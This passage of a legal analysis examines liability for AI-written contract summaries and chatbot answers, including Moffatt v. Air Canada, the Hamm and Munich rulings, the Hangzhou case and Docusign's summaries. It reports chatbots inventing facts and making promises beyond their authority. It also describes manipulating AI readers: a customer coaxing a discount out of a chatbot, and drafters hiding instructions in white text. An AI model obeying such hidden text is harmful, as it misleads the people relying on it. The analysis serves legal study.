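The penalty is a fine of up to $1,000, adjusted each year, for an insurer or a state or local government plan that "willfully fails to provide" the required information. Each affected person counts as a separate offence, so an insurer that deliberately withheld the information from 10,000 members could be fined up to $10 million before the yearly adjustment. A careless error carries no fine under this provision, even if it leads to a large hospital bill. The fine does not compensate members, so a member who has lost money needs another claim, such as estoppel or surcharge under ERISA where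 the courts allow it.

Insurers and plans must also notify members at least 60 days before a mid-year change in cover takes effect if the change would make the latest SBC materially wrong.

### The burst pipe under each design

Suppose a legislator applied each design to home insurance. As before, the policy has a 30-day limit, the pipe bursts on day 45 and the repairs cost £30,000. This time the owner read the leaflet when choosing the policy. If the leaflet had been correct, the owner would have bought a rival policy with a 60-day limit for £100 more, so the reliance loss is £29,900.

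| Design | Leaflet: "for up to 60 days" | Leaflet: "we cover burst pipes" |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus summary | Damages, if the owner meets national rules on proof | Possible damages, but the insurer can argue that the policy supplied the missing limit |
| Key information document | £29,900 in damages, if the owner proves reliance and national law measures the loss this way | The same, if the leaflet is misleading or lacks required contents |
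| Telecoms contract summary | Probably £30,000 under the contract | Probably nothing, because the exclusion is also in the contract |
| US health plan summary | No compensation; a fine if the insurer acted wilfully | No compensation; a fine if the insurer wilfully left out a required limitation |

A claim based on the key information document depends heavily on when the owner relied on it. If the owner would have bought the same policy anyway but hired a house-sitter for the trip, the decision that caused the loss came after the purchase. The special claim for damages would then probably fail, and the owner would need a different claim under national law.

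### Summaries that AI systems write

None of the four provisions mentions AI. Recent amendments to the Prospectus Regulation direct ESMA to write guidelines on plain language in summaries and to draft a standard layout, but these instructions don't mention AI either. BEUC's 2026 paper names AI tools as one of the developments telecoms regulators must keep up with and describes generative AI as an aid to fraud, but it does not discuss AI-written contract summaries.

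These duties still apply when a company uses AI to draft one of these documents, because they fall on the issuer, manufacturer, provider or insurer, and the provisions make no exception for text written by software. Under the American rule, a health plan that hires another firm to provide its SBCs must monitor the firm's performance. If the plan knows that an SBC breaks the rules and has the information needed to correct it, it must do so. If it lacks that information, it must tell the affected members and start taking steps to prevent a repetition.

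A chatbot's answer is less likely to fall under these rules, because each covers a particular document. An answer about a bond is not the prospectus summary, so Article 11's limit on liability would not protect the issuer, and ordinary national law would apply. A phone company's chatbot could misstate a price without the answer becoming part of the contract under Article 102(4), though the customer might have a claim on other grounds.

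Under the Regulation on packaged investments, marketing that gives specific information about a product must not contradict the key information document. A chatbot's answer that contradicts the document would break this rule if the answer counts as marketing. However, the Regulation's special claim for damages covers only the key information document itself.

An American health plan must provide its Summary of Benefits and Coverage (SBC) within seven business days when a member requests it or asks for "summary information about the health coverage". A member who asks the plan's chatbot to summarize the coverage has arguably made that request, and the plan could comply by having the chatbot attach the SBC to its answer.

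## The airline chatbot: Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer whose claim falls outside these statutes has to rely on the ordinary law of contract and negligence. Jake Moffatt did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on a company chatbot's wrong answer, and won C$650.88 in damages. Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada.

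### A refund within 90 days

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the bereavement rate, a reduced fare for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about these fares and kept a screenshot of the reply. According to the reply, customers who needed to travel immediately, or who had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

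The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to another page on the site, titled "Bereavement travel", which contradicted the reply. According to that page, the policy did not apply to requests made after the passenger had completed the trip.

Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day to ask about the size of the discount, and a representative said each flight would cost about $380. There was no evidence that the representative mentioned applying afterwards. Moffatt bought a $794.98 ticket for the next day and, on November 16, an $845.38 ticket home.

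Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17. After weeks of emails, Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link. The representative also wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund.

Moffatt applied the day before flying home, so the request for the second ticket was arguably in time even under the web page's rule, a point the decision does not discuss.

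### The five elements of negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt did not name a legal ground. Rivers treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which can arise when a seller does not take reasonable care to make its statements accurate. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss.

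Rivers found a duty of care in the relationship between a service provider and a consumer. Kenseth had to show that her insurer was a fiduciary, but here an ordinary commercial relationship was enough. After the representative's email, there was little dispute that the chatbot's information was inaccurate.

Air Canada's main defence was that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a static page or in a chat.

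The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's. Air Canada's argument seems to have been broader, since as worded it would also excuse the airline for what its human staff tell customers. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons thought the airline was drawing on vicarious liability, the law on when an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs. That comparison would not have helped much, because employers are usually liable for mistakes that employees make in doing their jobs. A chatbot also has no money and cannot be sued, so a customer who could claim only against the chatbot would recover nothing.

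Rivers found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. He gave little reasoning for this. The airline had offered no evidence about how it tested or monitored the system, and he inferred the lack of care almost directly from the wrong answer. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may effectively be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable however careful they were. *Moffatt* is weak evidence for that, because Air Canada never tried to show that it had been careful.

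Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was accurate and the other was not, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

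This reasoning is persuasive but incomplete. Both texts came from the same company, and a customer who noticed the contradiction still would not have known which to believe. But Rivers did not discuss whether it mattered that the link was inside the reply, where Moffatt could hardly have missed it. It probably did not matter, because the link looked like an offer of further information, and someone who has just received a complete answer, with a deadline and a form, has little reason to think that the next page will contradict it. The case would have been harder if the link had been labelled "check the conditions before you book".

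Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have paid full price to fly at the last minute. He had only Moffatt's word for this, but it was consistent with the evidence that Moffatt had asked about the discount before booking and had pursued the refund for months.

### The tariff that nobody produced

Air Canada also relied on its Domestic Tariff, which contains its contract terms for flights within Canada, but did not file the relevant part. Rivers wrote that a "sophisticated litigant" should know it cannot just assert what a contract says. He held that the airline had not proved a contractual defence, without deciding whether one existed.

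The tariff was presumably the binding document. The chatbot's reply and the web page were both summaries, and Rivers could only compare one with the other. *Moffatt* therefore does not settle what happens when a chatbot's answer contradicts the binding terms and the company puts those terms in evidence.

The outcome would probably have depended on what the tariff said. A term that merely ruled out applications after travel would have defeated a claim for the refund under the contract. It would not obviously have defeated a claim for negligent misrepresentation, because that claim presupposes that the statement was wrong. A term excluding liability for anything said outside the tariff would have been a greater threat to Moffatt's case, and Rivers would have had to decide whether it bound a consumer who had probably never seen it. Legal scholars discussed the point on a mailing list within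 days of the decision. One of them thought English law would offer at least two ways to challenge such a term (Hoyle, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, either. Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the reply may well have been text an employee wrote in advance. If so, the mistake was much like a misprint on a web page. Rivers's remark that static pages and chatbots are no different would extend the result to systems that compose their own answers. But he did not have to consider how much testing reasonable care requires when a system may word every answer differently.

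*Can statements by client facing AI Chatbots bind their owners* points out that the decision does not bind other tribunals or judges. Hedley (2024), who started the mailing list discussion, called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases to follow.

### How the tribunal reached $650.88

Moffatt asked for $880, treating $380 as the full price of each flight. Air Canada offered no evidence of a different bereavement fare. Rivers inferred that it had no such evidence and accepted the $380, but he found that taxes and airport charges were extra. The table redoes the calculation using the amounts in the decision.

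| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver |
|---|---|---|
| Fare paid | $695.00 | $681.00 |
| Fixed charges | $62.12 | $67.12 |
| Tax | $37.86 | $97.26 |
| **Total paid** | **$794.98** | **$845.38** |
| Bereavement fare | $380.00 | $380.00 |
| Fixed charges | $62.12 | $67.12 |
| Tax | $22.11 | $58.13 |
| **Total at the bereavement fare** | **$464.23** | **$505.25** |
| **Difference** | **$330.75** | **$340.13** |

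The differences add up to $670.88, so the award appears to be $20 short. Rivers made two $10 errors. He gave the bereavement fare for the first flight as $474.23, although its parts add up to $464.23. He also gave the total paid as $1,630.36, although the two tickets cost $1,640.36. The second error led him to wrongly correct Moffatt, who had accurately calculated the difference between the price paid and two $380 fares as $880.36.

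Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. It tried to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered as goodwill, but Moffatt denied accepting the coupon and the airline had no evidence to the contrary. The airline told Law360 Canada that it would comply with the ruling and considered the matter closed.

Rivers said damages should put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misrepresentation. That is reliance loss, but he awarded the discount the chatbot had promised. On his own findings, the two amounts differ. If Moffatt would not have flown at full price, the reliance loss is the whole $1,640.36 minus what the trip was worth to Moffatt, a bereaved grandchild, which is hard to calculate.

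The award has a simpler justification. Air Canada did offer reduced fares, apparently to people who applied before travelling. A correct answer would probably have led Moffatt to apply first and get the discount. If so, the reliance loss equals the promised refund. The two will often differ in insurance disputes. In the burst-pipe case, for example, a correct answer would not have extended the cover.

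### The Hamm ruling on "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick"

A higher court considered a similar defence in May 2026. Aesthetify, a German company that sells cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. In April 2025 a user asked it whether the company's managing directors, two doctors who appear in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes. When asked two further questions, it gave two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training. All three answers ended with an offer to book an appointment.

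Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, sent Aesthetify a warning letter. The company switched the chatbot off at once and had it changed, but would not sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements recurred. The organisation sued for an injunction under Germany's unfair competition statute.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot generated its answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided what it would say. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers were the company's own conduct. It relied on a 2021 ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice had attributed automatically generated contract documents to the business that offered the software. The Hamm judges recognised that the earlier software had assembled passages written by people, while a chatbot might not, but they thought this made no difference because both businesses had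 chosen to let software handle each request alone.

The judges saw the repair as proof of the company's control. Its contractor had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a specialist doctor, and had added a filter that removed the word from answers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company can usually block one particular error after someone has reported it, and an insurer could not filter out the word "covered" without making its chatbot useless. The insurer could still take the chatbot offline, which may be enough control.

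Aesthetify also claimed that it could not have foreseen the error, because its contractor had trained the chatbot only on accurate company texts, including the company's website. The court replied that foreseeability would matter if a third party had broken the law, and that a chatbot is not a third party. It added that Aesthetify would have lost even under the more lenient rules for third parties. People considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctors are specialists, and a careful business would have realised that the chatbot might invent an answer and dealt with the problem before launch. By the same reasoning, a home insurer should expect customers to ask about empty houses.

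Aesthetify's last argument was that users know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles, which were accurate. The court found no general experience to support this. It thought many consumers especially trust computer-generated answers because they consider machines less prone to error than people. It also thought Aesthetify would not have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. The court cited no research for its claim about trust, and a company might install a chatbot just to save on staff. Still, like Rivers, the court would not let a business excuse a chatbot's error by pointing to correct information elsewhere on its site.

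The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay the organisation €260 for the warning letter. No patient was a party, so the court did not have to decide whether anyone had relied on the answers or lost money. The chatbot had misstated the doctors' qualifications, so the case did not involve a binding document. The ruling is therefore most useful on attributing a chatbot's statements to the company. It is stricter than *Moffatt* on this point because its main reasoning does not require proof that the company was careless.

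The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the questions about attribution were new. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Later in May a Munich court held that a search engine operator could be responsible for false statements in an AI overview, as Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* reports.

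In June 2026 DLA Piper found no similar American decision. But California has passed a law, AB 316, that stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the claimant's own fault, so a company in Air Canada's position could argue that the customer should have clicked the link.

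### Promises that a chatbot had no authority to make

Air Canada's chatbot misstated an existing policy. A chatbot can also appear to make a new agreement. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes how this happened to Robert Brown, a homeowner in Draper, Utah. When his air conditioner broke down, his provider, Choice Home Warranty, sent a technician who got it running but warned that it would fail again. Brown asked for a replacement through the company's online chat. He turned down an offer that would have cost him $1,800 and proposed that the company pay him the maximum of $3,000 so he could buy a unit himself. He received a reply accepting the proposal and later messages assuring him that payment was under way.

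When no money came, Brown phoned and learned that he had been chatting with an AI system, which the company had been using for about a week and which was "miscommunicating to people". The company refused to pay. Katie Hass, director of Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, told KSL that a company is responsible for what its representatives say and that a robot can be a representative "in most circumstances". After KSL contacted the company, Brown received his $3,000. No court or regulator ruled on the dispute.

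A negligent misrepresentation claim might not have helped Brown much. KSL does not report that he bought a new unit or spent anything else because of the chat, so he may have had no reliance loss. To get the $3,000, he needed the agreement itself to be binding on the company, which would depend on whether the chatbot had authority to make it.

In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that courts should use apparent authority, the doctrine that helped T-Mobile USA against Selective. A business that puts a chatbot in its official customer service channel leads customers to believe it can speak for the business. Customers cannot tell which promises the business has authorised, but the business can set limits on the chatbot and monitor it. Hinojosa thinks courts can apply the doctrine without recognising AI as a legal person. Under Hinojosa's rule, customers like Brown would receive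 the whole promised sum, even if the business had a standard disclaimer.

The argument is weaker when the customer has reason to doubt the promise. In Hinojosa's own example, taken from a Reddit post, a customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British business's chatbot to create a discount and raise it to 80 per cent, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Apparent authority protects only a reasonable belief, and a customer who had to push that hard probably suspects that no manager would agree. The Hamm court declined to decide a related question, whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with slanted questions. Brown's case is much stronger because he made one proposal and, by his account, the contract allowed the company to pay cash instead of replacing the unit.

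### Insurers' chatbots

Insurers already use AI to talk to customers on a large scale. Liberate, which supplies AI agents to insurers and brokers, reports that it handles more than 3.5 million voice transactions a month. In *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?*, Hinton (2026) told Liberate's chief executive, Amrish Singh, about an airline that had disowned a wrong rebooking email because "AI sends those emails". Singh replied that the AI was working on the airline's behalf and that the mistake was part of the airline's errors and omissions risk, the risk of professional mistakes that businesses insure against. Hinton considers it unsettled who pays for mistakes about insurance cover.

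The few decisions so far do not resolve this question. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5285317*, from early 2025, concerned a home insurance customer who asked Aviva's chatbot how to turn off automatic renewal. The chatbot directed him to a "Details" section of his online account that he could not find. A human agent took over in the same chat, explained that the section might not appear until he had renewed, told him that the chatbot sometimes got things wrong and confirmed that the policy would not renew automatically. The customer complained mainly that the agent had been obstructive, and the ombudsman rejected the complaint. Because the agent had corrected the error within minutes, the ombudsman did not have to decide what Aviva would have owed if the customer had acted on it.

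The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6139574* is a more useful guide, although it did not involve a chatbot. The insurer Intact had wrongly handled a claim that belonged to another insurer. The ombudsman said the service would not hold a business to a mistake such as giving a customer incorrect information or accepting a claim it should have declined. If the service applied that approach to a chatbot that had wrongly confirmed cover for the burst pipe, the owner would not receive the £30,000 just because of the answer. The owner would have to show a loss caused by relying on it, and an owner who first asked after the pipe had burst might receive only a modest sum for the inconvenience.

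## AI summaries by companies outside the contract

Air Canada and Aviva each gave their own customers a chatbot, but other companies offer summaries of contracts they are not party to. In January 2026 Docusign, an American company that makes software for signing documents online, announced a feature that shows signers an AI-written summary of a contract before they sign and answers their questions about it.

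### Docusign's summary on the signing screen

A landlord, for example, uploads a lease to Docusign and invites the tenant to sign it. Docusign's AI engine, Iris, produces a plain-English overview of the key terms, and the tenant can type questions such as "What happens if I need to cancel?" Docusign (2026) promised answers "without digging through pages of legal text" and said people could "sign faster, with confidence". The feature started in the United States, Britain and Australia, and a Docusign blog post describes it as available worldwide for documents in English.

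An earlier version of the feature existed by mid-2025. In *How To Disable AI Summary*, a post on Docusign's user forum, bdwilliams (2025) complained about having to close the prompt at every signing. A Docusign moderator replied that the setting was on the sender's side. Signers could opt out only by not clicking the button that generates a summary.

Senders have a commercial reason to leave the feature on. *Trainer Tip* (Rodrigues, 2026), a post by a Docusign employee, recommends it for confidentiality agreements, HR forms and leases because it can "significantly improve your completion rates". Docusign says elsewhere that confused signers hesitate and some then abandon the agreement. But a tenant who hesitates over an unclear clause may be about to find a good reason not to sign. A correct explanation would help both sides, but a reassuring explanation that is wrong might raise the completion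 rate just as much.

Docusign cites a December 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans who regularly review or sign contracts. Nearly 60 per cent admitted agreeing to terms they did not fully understand, and nearly 75 per cent said an AI summary would make them more confident. Only 2 per cent said they skipped or skimmed agreements, which is hard to reconcile with research showing that most consumers do not read standard contracts. The survey measured confidence rather than understanding, and Schwarcz and colleagues found that confidence can rise while accuracy falls. Windows Central found it hard to imagine people using the feature except to avoid reading the contract.

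### Docusign's AI terms

In the AI terms attached to its services, Docusign (2025) warns that AI output may be "incorrect or otherwise undesirable". Neither the announcement nor the blog post gives signers this warning. The company gives no warranty for the output and says it is not legal advice. Under the terms, the customer owns the output and must review it for accuracy, "including through human review".

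The customer here is normally the sender, who pays for the account. But the sender cannot review an answer that the software writes while the signer waits. If the summary also appears only when the signer clicks a button, as the moderator described, the sender may not see it beforehand either. A landlord who uses one standard lease for hundreds of tenants could at least test the feature by asking it likely questions about that lease.

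Docusign also disclaims liability for AI output "to the extent AI output includes customer data". A contract summary consists almost entirely of information from the sender's document, which is presumably customer data, so the exclusion could cover nearly every summary. A court might read the exclusion more narrowly, for example as covering only errors already in the customer's document.

The terms cover "users" and website visitors, which Docusign defines in its general site terms. Docusign can therefore argue that the disclaimers apply to signers as well as paying customers.

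### A wrong summary of a lease

In a hypothetical 12-month lease at £1,200 a month, one clause lets the tenant leave on a month's notice, but a later clause allows her to give that notice only after the sixth month. The summary on the signing screen contradicts the lease: "You can leave at any time with one month's notice."

The tenant signs, gives notice after two months because of a new job, and moves out a month later. Under the lease she owes rent until the end of the seventh month, so she must pay £4,800 for the four months after she leaves, assuming the landlord finds no new tenant. With a correct summary, she would have rented a similar flat that cost £60 more a month but let her leave early without charge. Her reliance loss is £4,620, which is the £4,800 less the £180 she saved during the three months she lived there.

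The tenant's claim against the landlord is weak from the outset, because the lease governs and the duty to read applies fully. Unlike Sherri Fittro, who never received the master policy, the tenant had the lease on the same screen as the summary and signed it. If she claims negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt*, the landlord will reply that Docusign made the statement.

The tenant can point out that the landlord chose the signing service, controlled whether the summary appeared, and benefited if it persuaded her to sign. Under Docusign's terms, the landlord also owns the summary and is responsible for reviewing it. The tenant cannot enforce those terms, which are between the landlord and Docusign, but they undermine the landlord's claim to have had nothing to do with the summary.

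She could also argue apparent authority, since the landlord let Docusign describe the lease much as Selective let its agent describe its insurance. That argument is stronger if the landlord's logo appears above the summary than if the screen presents it as a Docusign tool, because the logo gives her more reason to think the landlord stands behind it. In many countries, a person can also undo a contract if the other side's false statement led them to sign it, though that would help her most if she discovered the error before moving in.

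To succeed against Docusign, the tenant would have to show that it owed signers a duty of care. Docusign's marketing helps her because it tells signers that they will "truly understand" what they are signing, and Docusign must expect them to act on the answers. Docusign would point to its disclaimers and to the lease, which appears beside the summary. Courts have enforced disclaimers for insurance certificates mainly where they appeared on the certificate itself. A disclaimer in separate terms gives the tenant less notice, and consumer law may limit its effect.

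If the landlord has to compensate the tenant, the landlord will have difficulty recovering the money from Docusign because the landlord agreed to do the checking. The tenant is therefore the most likely to bear the loss and Docusign the least likely, although only Docusign can improve the system that made the mistake.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

In January 2026 someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests after the name. Above the links Google displayed an AI Overview, its AI-written answer to a search, which described the company as "known for dubious business practices". According to the overview, the publisher lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and was connected with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the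 publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had written to and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced similar text. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

In its judgment of May 28, Munich Regional Court I (2026) treated the overviews as Google's own statements and prohibited most of the accusations. It reasoned that Google's system had gone beyond displaying search results by answering the question with a "yes", arranging the material under its own headings and adding advice on what to do. Above all, the system had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for the results because it had introduced the system and controlled its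 algorithms.

Google relied on a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, which requires a search engine to act against a linked page only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and that their operators cannot investigate pages written by strangers. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied, because links already make the internet usable without an overview, and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it. They left open whether Google must do so only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained. They added that the publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those websites had never made the accusations.

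At the hearing Google argued that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can open the links. The court answered that a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if further research would refute it. It compared the overview with a newspaper's front page. German courts recognise that some people read only the headline, and hold the newspaper responsible if the headline makes a complete statement by itself. The overview was equally self-contained and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

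Google prints a notice, "AI responses may include mistakes", in small grey text at the end of an overview and, for legal searches, adds advice to consult a professional. TCI Law notes in *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* that the judgment doesn't make clear whether the notice was there in January. The firm doubts that such an inconspicuous notice would change the result and suggests a prominent one at the top.

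The publishers asked for an injunction, not damages. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but the order is provisional. Foo (2026) reported on June 12, in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims*, that the company would appeal. German courts also disagree with each other. According to Grünecker, a Berlin court on June 1 rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results because users understand such texts as summaries of other people's websites. The Federal Court of Justice may give some guidance if it hears the *Aesthetify* case, as Vetrugno expects in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*.

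### A chatbot's promise in Hangzhou

A Chinese court was much less demanding of an AI company. On June 29, 2025, a man named Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the app repeated that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong. After he supplied details from the university's website, it acknowledged the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

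The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), although many reports date from January. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an article in the Chinese legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao, explains the court's reasoning in detail.

On the promise, the court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as a company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the app to convey its own intentions and had never indicated that it would be bound by the app's output. Liang also had no reasonable basis, in ordinary social expectations or business practice, for relying on a randomly generated promise.

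Liang could still have won damages for the false information, but the court required him to show fault. It classified the app as a service, which took it outside China's strict liability for defective products. The judges reasoned that such an app has no specific purpose to inspect its quality against, that its text is not usually highly dangerous, and that the company cannot adequately foresee or control what the app generates. They also thought strict liability might hold back the industry.

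The court then said that a careful provider must keep out illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use industry-standard technical measures to improve accuracy. Where major interests are at stake, the provider must also give a warning at the relevant moment. The court found that this company had done enough by putting notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places on the chat screen, and by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers.

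Liang also failed to prove any loss. He said the answer had made him miss the chance to apply and spend money on checking and on the lawsuit, but the court found no evidence of such harm and concluded that the false information had not materially affected his decision. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

### How the rulings apply to a contract summary

Neither case concerned a contract summary. The Munich publishers were the subject of a false statement, and Liang was a reader who could not show a loss. The tenant is a reader who lost £4,620, so neither ruling decides her case.

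The Munich reasoning would help her show that the summary was Docusign's own statement. Iris, like Google's system, writes a text in new words and a new order, and the right to leave "at any time" appears nowhere in the lease. Docusign could also check its summary more easily, because it has one source document instead of a collection of websites. But the injunction protected the publishers' reputation. It does not establish that the supplier of an AI text must compensate someone who acted on it. The ruling might be more useful to a landlord or insurer than to the tenant, at least if an outside company damages their reputation by misdescribing their terms.

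Her position is weaker than that of Google's users on whether readers should check the original text. She was about to sign the lease, whereas most people who read a search overview are not about to accept legal obligations under the pages it links to. Her reply is that Docusign offered the summary precisely so that she would not have to work through the text.

Under the Hangzhou approach, she could prove loss and causation if the court believed she would have rented the other flat. The main dispute would be over fault. The court's reasons for leniency apply less well to Docusign than to a general-purpose app, because a contract summary has a specific purpose and anyone can check it against the document. Signing a lease also seems to call for a specific warning, such as a line telling the tenant to read the notice clause before relying on the answer. A general disclaimer in separate terms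 would probably not be enough.

However, she could not hold Docusign to the summary as a promise. The Hangzhou court refused to enforce an offer of money from the company's own app, so it would be very unlikely to make Docusign pay her rent because its software misdescribed a lease between other parties.

The two courts disagree less about warnings than their results suggest. The Munich judges stressed that the overview gave no sign of being unreliable, while the Hangzhou judges relied on notices throughout the app. A warning can alert a reader, but it doesn't protect a publisher whose customers believe the accusation. Courts therefore have a reason to give disclaimers more weight in claims by readers, like the tenant, than in claims by the people an AI text describes.

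### Readers who use their own assistant

A tenant who distrusts the signing screen can paste the lease into a general-purpose assistant. If the answer is wrong, any claim she has is against the assistant's provider, much as Liang's was. As these tools spread, a court might also decide that people who never use them no longer have an excuse for not knowing what they signed.

Arbel and Becher considered third-party AI summaries before ChatGPT existed, in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022). The smart readers they describe can simplify a contract, adapt the explanation to the person, interpret the terms and compare them with those of other companies. In The Regulatory Review's *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), they give an example based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. A licence for a tablet computer applies Californian law, except that "a consumer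 based in the United Kingdom" gets the law of the place where they live. In GPT-3's explanation, the law of your country applies "if you live in the UK", with the word "consumer" left out. The omission makes no difference to most buyers, but a British business owner who bought the tablet for work would get the wrong answer.

Many courts that relax the duty to read do so because contracts are hard to understand. In *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, Benoliel and Becher (2019) tested the sign-up agreements of 500 popular American websites and found them about as hard to read as academic articles. If a free tool can explain such a text in seconds, a judge may see less reason for leniency. Arbel and Becher worry that judges and policymakers will "relax their guard prematurely".

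They worry partly that the tools make mistakes. People may not use them even if they are free. A tool may also repeat a term that no court would enforce, and the reader may then obey it. According to a machine-generated summary of the article on Arbel's website (Arbel 2022), readers currently have little recourse against the tool's producer or the seller when an explanation is wrong. (The site advises visitors to rely on the full paper, and the summary omits Becher as an author.) If courts extended the duty to read under these conditions, readers would lose protection against the drafter without gaining a claim against anyone else.

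Drafters might also word contracts to mislead the AI tools that summarize them. Arbel and Becher call this an adversarial attack, which they define as "exploiting the statistical nature of machine learning models" (quoted in Jotwell, a journal of scholarly reviews). A company could test different versions of a cancellation clause on popular assistants and keep the one the assistants describe most favourably. It could also hide an instruction to the assistant in white text on a white page. Hidden text would be strong evidence of deceit, and a court might treat the drafter much as the Second Circuit treated CIGNA. But a company that chose a misleading version of a clause could say that every word was visible and true. Arbel and Becher think the legal system is poorly equipped to detect or deter such manipulation.

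The opposing case also draws on their article, where they suggest that the failure to read may be a technological problem rather than an ethical one that calls for legal intervention, and that tools could eventually make this justification for consumer protection obsolete. Even a minority of informed customers may push companies to offer better terms, which would benefit people who never use a tool. And the duty to read has always rested on the idea that someone who could have learned a term and chose not to should accept the risk. That idea fits better as the tools become cheaper and more accurate. The tools have improved greatly since GPT-3, and Arbel and Becher later tested how well newer models perform in *How Smart Are Smart Readers* (2025).

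This case is persuasive when a tenant ignored a tool that would have given her the right answer, but much less so when she asked and got a wrong answer, because she then did what the extended duty would require. A court could try to distinguish the two tenants by asking what a competent assistant would have told each of them. But the answer may vary with the assistant, the date and the wording of the question, and the parties would have to reconstruct it years later. The landlord in the Docusign example would also have an awkward new argument that the tenant could have typed one more question.

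*The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, by Ayres and Schwartz, proposes requiring large sellers to find out periodically what their customers believe the terms to be. A term at least as good as the median customer expects would be enforceable, even if the seller had buried it in the text and nobody had read it. The proposal does not mention AI, but it would work differently once many customers relied on the same tool. If most tenants had read in the tool's summary that they could leave at any time, the six-month limit would be worse than the median tenant expected, and the landlord's survey would reveal the misunderstanding. If only one tenant got a faulty answer from her own assistant, the median would not shift, so the proposal would not protect her.

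## Experiments on how faithful AI summaries of contracts are

A tenant who asks an AI assistant about her lease cannot easily tell whether the answer is right. Researchers have measured how often AI output about contracts, insurance claims and other long documents is wrong. The error rates they found range from about 1 per cent to more than 50 per cent, partly because they tested different models and tasks and defined errors differently.

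### Three tests of a faithful summary

The least demanding definition of faithfulness, which can be called the support test, requires every claim in the summary to follow from the document. The retention test requires the summary to keep every provision that changes an outcome. The outcome test requires a reader who has only the summary to reach the document's answer in every scenario on a list.

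In the burst-pipe case, the sentence "the policy covers water damage from burst pipes" passes the support test because a clause in the policy grants this cover. It fails the retention test because it leaves out the 30-day vacancy exclusion. It also fails the outcome test if the list of scenarios includes a pipe that bursts on day 45 of a trip, since the reader expects £30,000 and the policy pays nothing. But if the family is at home in every scenario, the same sentence gets a perfect score, because the outcome test only detects omissions that affect the listed scenarios.

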